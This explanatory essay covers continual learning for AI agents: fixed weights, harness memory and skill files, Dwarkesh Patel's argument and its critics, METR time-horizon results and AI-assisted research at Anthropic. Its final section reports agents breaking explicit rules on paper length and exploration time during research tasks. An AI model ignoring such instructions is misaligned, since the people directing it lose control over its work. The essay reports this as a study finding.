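# Why capable AI agents are said to need continual learning, and what the term means

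## What an agent keeps and loses once it is at work

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a many-step task, such as fixing a software fault or closing a company's monthly accounts, with little or no human direction. The agents discussed here run on a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces text. Much of the work companies give agents recurs, and a person doing it would learn how the company does things within a few weeks. Whether an agent learns this too depends on where information goes when a task ends. Researchers discuss this as continual learning, a term the sources use in several ways.

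### Training, and why the weights then stay fixed

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the output it should have given, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

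The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model trains on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, either with further examples from a chosen field or with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

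During deployment, when the model does work for users, its weights normally stay as training left them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, gives the everyday example of a user praising an answer in a chat, which does not change the weights.

Developers have several reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the cost of training infrastructure, the risk of catastrophic forgetting (a sharp loss of an earlier ability caused by learning something new) and the need to repeat evaluation and safety checks after every update. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the last of these as the deciding constraint. After release, a model accumulates a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights.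 If the weights change, the evidence strictly speaking describes a different model. Transformer also points out that if the weights changed with every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily push a model toward racist output, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training over time.

The weights stay fixed only until the developer updates the model. Developers collect feedback from use and release updated versions, often after further fine-tuning (additional training on a smaller set of examples). Bengio and colleagues describe this fine-tuning as a way to keep large models current without repeating pre-training. A user's correction can therefore change the weights eventually, but only if the developer chooses to train on it.

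### From a model to an agent

A model by itself turns one text into another. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) adopts the definition of an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including prompts, stored notes, skill files, tools and control code. Some writers call much the same thing scaffolding.

The two parts work in a loop, which *SkVM* (2026) describes. The harness passes the task to the model. The model produces reasoning and a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file or run a command. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model uses this longer text to produce its next request. The loop continues until the task is done.

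At each step, the model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the text it can process at one time. Current windows hold from a few hundred thousand to a million or more tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness normally clears the context at the end of a session, which is one continuous run of an agent.

A model can improve within a session without any change to its weights. If its context window contains three invoices with the right budget code beside each, the model will often code a fourth correctly. Doing better at a task because of material in the context window is called in-context learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts that researchers demonstrated it in 2020 on a broad range of tasks, using models with fixed weights. The improvement lasts as long as the material remains in the window.

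An agent can lose information even within a single session. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for users of Anthropic's models, describes a research agent that has to read eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, or roughly 329,000 tokens in total. A model's recall of what is in its context window becomes less accurate as the window fills. One common remedy is compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a summary. The summary omits detail by design, and some of that detail may matter later.

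### Where something learned at work could stay

Information from an agent's work could end up in six main places, which differ in how long they last and who can change them.

| Place | What it can hold | How long it lasts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The conversation, instructions and tool results so far | Until the session ends, or until compaction drops the detail | The user, the agent and the harness |
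| Stored notes | Facts, preferences, corrections | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes them | The user, and the agent where the harness allows it |
| Skill files | Written procedures for a kind of task | Across sessions, until someone edits or deletes them | The user or the user's organisation, and the agent where the harness allows it |
| Tools | Programs that the agent can call | Until someone replaces or removes them | Software developers, and in part the agent |
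| Control code | The loop itself, and checks that run at set points | Until the next software update or change of settings | The harness's developer, and the user through settings |
| Weights | Knowledge and skills from training | As long as that version of the model is in use | The model's developer, or a customer with access to fine-tuning |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses both instruction files, which people write, and "auto memory", notes the agent writes for itself, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The harness loads both into the context window at the start of every session, but for the agent's own notes it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever limit comes first. The agent opens more detailed files when it needs them. Anthropic says the notes stay on one machine until the user or the agent edits or deletes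 them. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a comparison of four harnesses, reports that OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode also read a persistent instruction file at the start of each session.

A skill file differs from a note mainly in when it loads. It describes a multi-step procedure and enters the context window only when the user calls for it or the agent judges it relevant. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that notes accumulate experience without marking which parts are relevant to the current task, while skills record a routine that works but are not automatically updated with lessons from later use.

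Notes and skill files affect the agent only as text in its window, so there is no guarantee that it will follow them. Anthropic warns that Claude may not follow an instruction file, especially if the file is vague or conflicts with another. It recommends hooks for rules that must hold every time. A hook is a command in the control code that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model decides, so the agent is much less likely to miss it.

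Agents can also write some of their own tools during a task. People still design the larger system, though, and *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) leaves it to that system to control which code may run, persist and be reused. The harness also changes for reasons unrelated to any one user's work. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), its code changes much faster than developers retrain models, and an update can alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. An agent may therefore do better in its fourth month only because it is running on newer software.

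*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that research attention has shifted from the model's weights toward the memory and tools outside them. Memory systems now persist across sessions, and agents build up their own libraries of skills instead of relying on sets of tools that developers fixed in advance.

### One correction in six months of accounts

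Suppose a small firm uses an agent to do its monthly accounts for six months, with one session each month. The agent matches invoices to bank payments, assigns every cost to a budget, posts the entries to the ledger and writes a short report. In the first month, it charges a cleaning company's first invoice to the office budget. The bookkeeper corrects the agent, explaining that this supplier's invoices must always be split, 60 per cent to the office budget and 40 per cent to the warehouse budget.

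The example assumes an agent more competent at bookkeeping than current models have shown themselves to be. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 160 tasks that accountants had written and solved, including reconciling accounts and posting transactions. As of July 2026, no model had solved more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks on all eight attempts, and the highest share that any model had solved at least once in eight attempts was 21.5 per cent. Such weakness would cause the firm problems in the first month, before the agent's memory became an issue.

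An agent that is able at the start can do a firm's accounts well in the first month, with no earlier work for the firm to draw on. To get better through work, it must keep something from the earlier months that helps it do the accounts better in later ones.

The correction stays in the context window for the rest of month one, until the session ends, so the agent will probably split the cleaning company's remaining invoices correctly. This is in-context learning, which needs no special setup. If the session runs long enough for compaction, though, the summary might mention that the bookkeeper made a correction but omit the percentages.

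**With no notes**, the harness starts the agent in month two with an empty context window and the same weights as before. Neither contains anything about the cleaning company, so the agent is likely to charge the whole invoice to the office budget again, and the bookkeeper may have to give the same correction six times. The corrected entries are still in the ledger, and an agent that looks up last month's postings might find the split and copy it. But the agent has to think of checking them, and they record only how someone treated those particular invoices, without establishing a standing rule.

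**With notes**, the agent (or the bookkeeper) writes the rule into a file during month one. The harness loads the file at the start of month two, and the agent splits the invoice without a reminder. This works only if the note is accurate, gets into the context window and is followed by the agent. The note must also be kept up to date. If the firm gives up the warehouse in month four and nobody changes the file, the agent will keep charging 40 per cent to a budget that no longer exists.

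Tablan and colleagues tested a similar case by giving agents 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank to attempt four times each. One version of the agent could search about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts, and its results stayed about the same. Another received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and wrote a short rule into a memory store. With the model Mistral Large, this second version succeeded 2.6 times as often as the first, averaged over all attempts. With Claude Sonnet 5, the success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. The rules also helped a model other than the one that wrote them, which suggests that the firm's note could remain useful after a change of model.

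However, the bank's tasks repeated unchanged, and each correction was the verified answer to a task that would recur. This is like dealing with a supplier who bills every month. It is weaker evidence about an agent that has to apply an old lesson to a new problem, and people disagree about whether written notes are enough for that. The researchers also work for The Memory Company, whose memory product the experiment used.

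**With retraining**, the rule would move into the weights, and the agent could split the invoice with nothing about the rule in its context window. This takes more effort than the bookkeeper's one sentence of instruction, because someone has to turn that sentence into training examples, run the training and check that the model has not become worse at the rest of its work. If the developer retrains the model that all its customers share, the rule is useless to every other firm and might mislead an agent that handles a similar supplier elsewhere. Transformer reports that Google lets business customers train a small set of additional weights on top of a Gemini model whose own weights stay frozen. The firm could keep its rule in such an add-on, separate from everyone else's. The agent would still need a note or a reminder until the training is finished. When the firm gives up the warehouse in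 month four, it would have to train the add-on again or override it with an instruction, whereas a note would need only an edit.

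## The argument that agents must accumulate experience

The bookkeeper's rule about the cleaning company fits in one sentence, so a note is enough to preserve it from month to month. But someone who has kept the firm's books for years also knows things nobody has written down, such as which suppliers tend to bill twice and how much detail the owner likes in the monthly report. The argument that agents need continual learning is mainly about this kind of knowledge.

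Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the argument in a widely read essay from June 2025, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). In it, he explained why he doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was only a few years away. Definitions of AGI vary, but Patel means, roughly, an AI that could take over almost all office and other knowledge work.

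### Patel's reasoning and his own trials

His reasoning has four steps:

1. Much of a worker's value comes from what they learn on the job, by picking up context, examining their own failures and finding small improvements.
2. Current agents lose most of what they learn during a session when it ends.
3. Neither better prompts nor purpose-built training makes up for this loss.
4. Agents will therefore fall short of people in open-ended jobs, however able they are at the start.

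Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his podcast using language models. He asked models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips worth posting on social media and write essays with him a passage at a time. These are short, self-contained tasks with text as input and output, so they ought to suit a language model well. Patel rated the models five out of ten, which he thought impressive, but it bothered him that they did not improve. He could rewrite the prompt, but he could not give them general feedback as he would to an employee and see the work get better over the following weeks.

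The models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, and he replaced them with his own text. Once the model had his versions in its context window, it began to make good suggestions, but this improvement did not carry over to the next session.

To explain why better prompts would not help, Patel compares two ways of teaching a child the saxophone. Normally the child blows into it, listens to the sound and adjusts. In the other, the teacher sends the child away after one mistake and writes detailed instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. If that student fails, the teacher improves the instructions for the one after. Patel thinks nobody would learn the saxophone this way, yet users have no other way to teach a language model.

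Reinforcement learning can train a model further, but it needs a practice environment, software in which the model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Patel's human editors became very good without anyone building such an environment for each part of their job. They noticed small things, thought about what his audience liked and changed how they worked. A smarter model might one day turn a bit of general feedback into its own practice problems, but Patel expected this to be hard and doubted it would work for every kind of task.

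Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that even then AI would automate white-collar tasks within five years, because companies could easily collect the data to train models on them. Patel agreed that models could already do many of these tasks to some extent, but he still paid a person to tidy his transcripts because the person learned his preferences.

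### How well each step holds up

Workers improve with practice, but Patel does not measure how much of their value comes from it. His main evidence is a few editors he knows well. Some of what people learn in a new job is information an employer could give an agent in writing on the first day, like the budget split for the cleaning company. The argument depends on how much of what workers learn cannot be written down, and Patel does not estimate that.

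Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised another difficulty in a comment on the essay, which the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) published with other readers' replies. Patel distinguishes learning on the job from raw intelligence, but many people would count how quickly someone learns a job as part of their intelligence. If they are right, developers who make models more capable overall may also be making them better learners, even without working on continual learning.

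The claim that agents lose most of what they learn is true of agents without notes but too strong for agents that keep them. Patel's main objection is that writing experience down loses the part that matters. He found that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary made during compaction had left out the reason for it. A programmer can prevent this failure with a comment beside the code, but it is much less clear what an editor could write down to pass on a feeling for what an audience enjoys. People disagree about whether long context windows and written notes can preserve enough of this knowledge. The research organisation Epoch AI treats long context as one possible approach to continual learning in *The huge potential implications of long context inference*.

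The saxophone comparison is a poor guide to the jobs Patel gave the models. Playing an instrument is a physical skill, and written instructions leave out most of what a player has to learn with the lips and fingers. Editing a transcript is work on text. In Patel's trial, a few rewritten paragraphs were enough to improve the model's next suggestions, which suggests that a model can learn this task from text. He does not report trying the obvious next experiment, which is to save those paragraphs and load them at the start of every session. The bank experiment by Tablan and colleagues suggests that this could help, at least with tasks that recur.

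Greenblatt also disputed what Patel wrote about training. In his view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example (lower sample efficiency). He regards both as differences of degree, and developers are reducing them. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had yet made this easy to use. He cited no experiment on such tasks.

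A different objection to the conclusion about open-ended jobs is that agents may fall short for reasons unrelated to learning at work. Greenblatt thought this was true of most useful tasks. In mid-2025, software agents could not match people who had three hours for a task, and a person learns little about a job in three hours. He attributed the agents' failures to confusion and poor handling of work with many steps. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, but the accounting tests described earlier suggest that the problem persists in other work. An agent that does badly on its first day needs to be more capable, whereas Patel's argument applies to the gap that opens later, as the person improves and the agent does not.

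### The case of AI research

The argument is stronger when applied to AI research. Human researchers improve over years by reading and writing proposals, code, critiques and papers, and by learning which of their ideas failed and why. Agents now take part in most of these activities, and together they gather research experience far faster than any person could. Yet as of 2026, no agent has become as good as an experienced researcher at taking a project from first idea to finished paper.

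More practice might have helped the agents in Patel's trials. Lack of practice is a less plausible explanation here, because the agents have already practiced and have not become skilled. A junior researcher who follows good advice predicts an experiment's result, compares the prediction with what happened, and asks what the difference implies for the next project. Users can prompt an agent to do the same and to keep a research log, which helps somewhat. No one has yet found a way to make agents consistently identify the lesson that matters and routinely apply it in later work.

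The total is misleading, however, because the experience is scattered across a huge number of separate sessions for different users, and no single agent has access to more than a sliver of it. A thousand interns in their first week have also worked for about twenty years between them, but nobody would expect any of them to have the judgement of a twenty-year veteran. The comparison shows that agents' experience does not accumulate, but not how good they would be if it did. An agent that misjudges its own results might retain the wrong lessons. To find out how much accumulated experience helps, researchers have to test the same agent on the same tasks with and without the experience it has kept.

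### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that agents need continual learning may mean any of these:

- Agents do less well without it. This would be false if agents with access to their past experience did no better than the same agents without it.
- It is one of several things that agents lack. This would be false if continual learning alone could make today's agents as useful as experienced employees.
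- It is the main bottleneck. This would be false if other improvements, such as better reasoning, closed most of the gap between agents and employees.
- It is necessary for general intelligence. This would be false if a system could do almost every job without it.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, treats continual learning as one of several abilities that agents lack. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he suggested thinking of an agent as an employee or intern and asking why nobody would yet give it that person's work. His answer was that agents are not intelligent enough, cannot handle enough kinds of input, cannot operate a computer properly and do not remember what people tell them. He did not rank these problems, and he expected solving them all to take about a decade, an estimate he admitted was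 based on intuition and some 15 years of watching other people's predictions. He is also wary of modelling AI on animals, unlike the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, who wants agents that learn from their own experience throughout their existence.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has his own company, Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that Patel's emphasis on continual learning was "important and correct". He thinks the term AGI has misled people into imagining a finished system that can do everything from the start. People, by contrast, have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they learn what they need as they go. Sutskever therefore imagines even a superintelligence as something like a gifted 15-year-old who knows little and goes off to learn programming or medicine, so some of its learning would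 happen during deployment.

This makes learning on the job part of his goal, but he does not call its absence the main bottleneck. When Patel asked what part of the current approach needed the most thought, Sutskever said the most fundamental problem was that models generalise far worse than people, meaning they are worse at applying what they have learned to cases that differ from the examples. A system could keep everything it had learned and still have this problem. Patel suggested that this might involve two separate problems, the amount of data models need and the difficulty of teaching them what one wants, and that only the second resembled continual learning.

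Patel himself came closest to the bottleneck claim in June 2025, when he called the lack of continual learning the fundamental problem with language models. Even then, he described the use of ordinary computer programs as a separate obstacle. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person by 2032.

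The strongest of the four claims appears in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), which quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge observed that companies spend billions of dollars on experts to write questions and example answers for models, and he took this as a sign that the models lack a core of learning which any real AGI must have. Whether he is right depends partly on how one defines AGI. In the essay, Patel defines it as something like the ability to automate 95 per cent of knowledge work jobs completely. Under that definition, a system that did those jobs without continual learning would refute the claim. If AGI instead means something that learns the way a person does, the claim is true by definition, and no system's performance at work could refute it.

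### From a sudden jump to gradual progress

In the June essay, Patel expected a very large jump in the value of AI once developers solved continual learning. Copies of one model could work in different jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, which people cannot do. The model would in effect be learning every job at once, and Patel thought it might quickly become superintelligent without any further advance in its algorithms. But he expected companies to release a flawed early version first.

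By December Patel no longer expected the first company with continual learning to leave its rivals behind. He now compared continual learning with in-context learning, which developers are still improving years after it was first demonstrated. He predicted that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning and that it would be real progress, but that human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. He expected rivals to work out how each advance worked and copy it. He also expected diminishing returns, since the first thousand agents working as consultants might learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand less.

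Patel also expected that by 2030 companies would have made significant progress on continual learning but would not have automated all knowledge work, because they would have discovered some other missing ability. That brings him closer to Karpathy's view that continual learning is only one of the missing parts.

The December essay adds an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They pay other firms to build practice environments that train models to use a web browser, say, or to make financial models in Excel. Patel reasons that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not close if they aren't. He concedes that companies would train a model once to use a browser even if models learned well at work, because that is cheaper than having each copy learn separately. His argument therefore applies best to skills that only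 one workplace needs.

He gives an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a model would be easy to train. Patel agrees that it could be done, but says the model would have to be trained for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the laboratory would need more training for its next small task. A human assistant needs only an explanation and some practice. Patel thinks nearly every job consists of tasks like this, which vary from day to day.

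Some people expect AI to get around this obstacle by automating AI research first. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, responded to the June essay by giving even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He wrote in the Dwarkesh Podcast comments that he expects AI that can do all the coding to speed up research so much that ideas due in 2032 arrive in 2028. He imagines a crude first version, in which developers fine-tune the model on recent work every week and later every day.

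In a December essay, Patel called it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. A commenter replied that they would need no special insight, only the ability to do ordinary research faster, so that 5 to 15 years of remaining work took one to three. But if good AI research depends on judgement that people gain only through years of practice, agents that cannot accumulate experience may speed up the coding and still leave the hard choices to people.

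Patel also rejects the idea that businesses have been slow to adopt AI merely because new technology takes time to spread. He borrows a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who notes that skilled and experienced immigrants fit into a new economy immediately and expects AGI to do the same. But the comparison fits poorly with Patel's own argument, because newcomers who are useful straight away must have brought much of their value with them. They learned their skills in earlier jobs, but a model also arrives with the results of long training. The comparison doesn't show how much either would still have to learn after arriving.

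### Why practice has to be repeatable

In June 2026 Patel returned to the subject in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast. He begins with the strongest case against his own view. AI companies are betting that training models on millions of tasks in thousands of practice environments will make them general problem solvers. Models learn very inefficiently during training, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If the resulting model learns well within a session, and its context window can hold six months of work, its weights may not need to change.

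Patel replies that models had improved much more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding or mathematics, even though a program can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website, just as it can check whether code works. He argues that for models to improve quickly, a task must also be what he calls "grindable", meaning that a developer can run it many times in parallel from exactly the same starting point.

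Coding meets this condition well. A developer can make a thousand identical copies of a piece of software with a missing feature and set an agent to work on each. The training algorithm then rewards whatever the successful agents did differently. Training agents to use Amazon's checkout is harder, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents on its real website. The developer has to build a replica first, which currently takes a lot of human labour. Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once AI can write faithful replicas itself.

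No one can make such a replica for many other kinds of work. Patel's examples include building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. The results may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision won it. People still learn from such experience, though it is scarce and its lessons are ambiguous. Patel concludes that AI will have to do the same, because no other training data exists for these skills.

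His explanation of the slow progress in computer use is plausible but hard to separate from others he mentions: pre-training includes far less good material on computer use than text, and video fills the context window quickly. Training models on replicas of common programs would be a fairer test. If they improved as fast as they did at coding, repeatability would look like the main cause. If they still lagged, the shortage of visual data would be a better explanation.

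When tasks offer little repeatable practice, an agent has to learn more from each experience, but this doesn't necessarily require continual learning. The agent could in principle learn within one long session and keep nothing afterwards. Patel doubts that training on short tasks would produce an agent that can do this. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may do worse when they serve longer contexts than they trained on. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, since a model's difficulty with longer text is weak evidence about whether it can learn to run a business.

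Another reply is that many copies of an agent can make up for slow learning. The commenter on Patel's December essay imagined tens of thousands of agents that collect data at work, identify a skill they lack and create the training for it. Even if they needed a thousand times as much data as a person, together they might learn a new job sooner. This would suit accounting, where thousands of firms close their books every month. The commenter admitted that it would not work for winning a war, because nobody can send each of a thousand copies into a different war.

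Patel also complained in 2026 that AI companies discard their most valuable data. He said that 30 to 50 per cent of their computing goes to running models for users and that this work does almost nothing to improve the models, although only deployment reveals a model's real mistakes and the inner workings of organisations. He compared the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets one classroom case study after another but never an internship. "Discard" is too strong, since developers do train on some user feedback. They also have reasons not to use much of the rest, because a customer's accounts may be confidential and the record of a session often does not show whether the work was any good.

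Patel's use of the term also narrowed. In 2025 he complained that models did not get better with use, a problem that a good enough system of notes would have solved. In 2026 he uses continual learning to mean updates to a model's weights from deployment, which no system of notes can provide.

### Whether useful systems must learn as people do

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, rejects the comparison with human workers. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the path AI is on. He compares language models to airliners, which were inspired by birds but fly quite differently. He thinks language models already reason, though not as people do, and expects them to learn continually in their own way too. In his view, companies need only keep scaling up their systems, and the result will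 be indistinguishable from human learning. He also thinks current models already amount to AGI, so he rejects the claim that AGI requires continual learning.

Lambert also questions whether anyone should want a drop-in replacement for a worker. A tool that helps people do their jobs can be very valuable without learning those jobs. He had noticed ChatGPT's memory feature getting much better, and expected more powerful models to make such features seem almost magical within 18 months.

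Part of this reply misses Patel's point. Patel wants his AI video editor to understand his channel after six months as well as a human editor would, whether that understanding is stored in weights, in notes or in something not yet invented. Lambert agrees that systems will have to take in a great deal of context and will keep learning, so he accepts that continual learning makes them better. He denies that it is a bottleneck, because he thinks companies will get it from scaling they are doing anyway. That is a forecast, and his observations about ChatGPT's memory are no stronger evidence than Patel's observations about his transcripts. Lambert's point about tools is stronger. A firm can rearrange its work so that people keep the parts that depend on experience and agents do the rest, and it may gain a great deal even if no agent ever replaces an employee. Patel's estimate about white-collar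 jobs does not count such gains.

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) makes a more careful objection. He thinks continual learning, which he defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, is important but "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal. He believes language models are weakest where learning ought to build on itself. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Models have trained on an enormous number of tasks but still do not learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as one might hope. Even if a mathematician learns a new field more efficiently, a model can still reach new insights in it, as models recently appear to have done.

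This is a good answer to anyone who claims that AI will never do a particular task without continual learning. If the task matters enough, a developer can collect data for it and train a model in advance. That doesn't mean a model could do a whole job this way. The biologist's work was a series of small tasks that no developer had foreseen, and few of them would have been worth the cost of separate training. A model that learns quickly within a session could still handle each one from a good explanation, but it would need the explanation again every time the task came back. A laboratory would have to weigh the staff time spent re-explaining against the cost of an assistant who needs to be told only once.

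## How far agents with fixed weights have come since 2025

Developers have released several generations of models since Patel published his argument in June 2025, and agents still normally run on fixed weights. There is now some evidence to test his argument. The four claims differ on how much agents can improve through new releases alone.

If continual learning is necessary for general intelligence, no series of releases will produce an agent that can do almost every job. If it is the main bottleneck, new models should get better at self-contained tasks but improve little at work that depends on knowing the employer, project or field. If it is one of several missing abilities, each release should close part of the gap, and the remaining failures should have several causes. The weakest claim, that agents do less well without continual learning, implies nothing about how good they will become.

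### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

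OpenAI's o3, which METR added to its results in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result as "at least" 16 hours. Doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to only six or seven hours by then.

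METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the result does not support a precise rate of growth. The two figures also come from different sets of tasks, because METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, though its new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the margins of error of the old ones. Even so, a rise from under two hours to about two working days in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the idea that fixed weights were about to stop agents improving. Greenblatt had objected to Patel that agents could not yet match people who had three hours for a task, but the best agents have since passed that point on METR's tasks.

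Agents with fixed weights have also become better at learning within a session. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. A thousand separate one-hour problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. To succeed at a long task, an agent has to build on what it found out earlier in the session.

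But the measurements don't cover most of Patel's argument, which is about the months after someone is hired. The tasks are self-contained, and the experts start them knowing as little about the project as the agent does. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and says explicitly that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do what a professional who knows the job does in a day. A model could reach a very long time horizon without contradicting Patel's claim. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

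### AI research at Anthropic

Evidence from a real workplace is more relevant to the argument. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that this figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI identifies a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

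This is Anthropic's account of its own product, based on internal records such as Slack messages, which its own models rated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. It is also hard to tell from the share which work Claude leads, and it may be the quarter that depends least on experience. Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it can train its next model for the work its staff do.

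In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after an 11-week investigation in which its researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

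These results count against the bottleneck claim, at least in its strongest form. AI research depends heavily on experience, and agents that keep little of theirs have apparently helped to speed it up a great deal. However, they did so mostly as assistants to human researchers, who remain in control and can remember which earlier experiments failed. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

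METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Its analysis of bottlenecks would be the most direct evidence on the question, but Anthropic redacted it. METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether METR looked at the experience that agents lose between sessions, or what it concluded if it did.

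### Two rejected papers

Agents do much worse when they have to run a whole research project themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for computing experiments and full access to the web, though the answers were not yet online. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

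The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human researchers had started with. They did worse when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. One agent, studying the personas that language models adopt, had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a way to detect when new data differs from what a model expects. After a few failed attempts, it argued that no such detector could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

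Some of this looks like inexperience. Years of writing papers and having them rejected teach a researcher how strong a result must be and which data will convince a sceptic. Both agents relied on small or artificial data sets that the reviewers found unconvincing.

Other failures are harder to explain this way. The agents broke explicit rules on the length of the paper and the time to spend exploring, which Kirgis and colleagues blame partly on what happens to instructions during compaction. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, so the agents had plenty of criticism to learn from. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, yet they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Remembering earlier projects may not help an agent that makes so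 little use of the reviews it already has.

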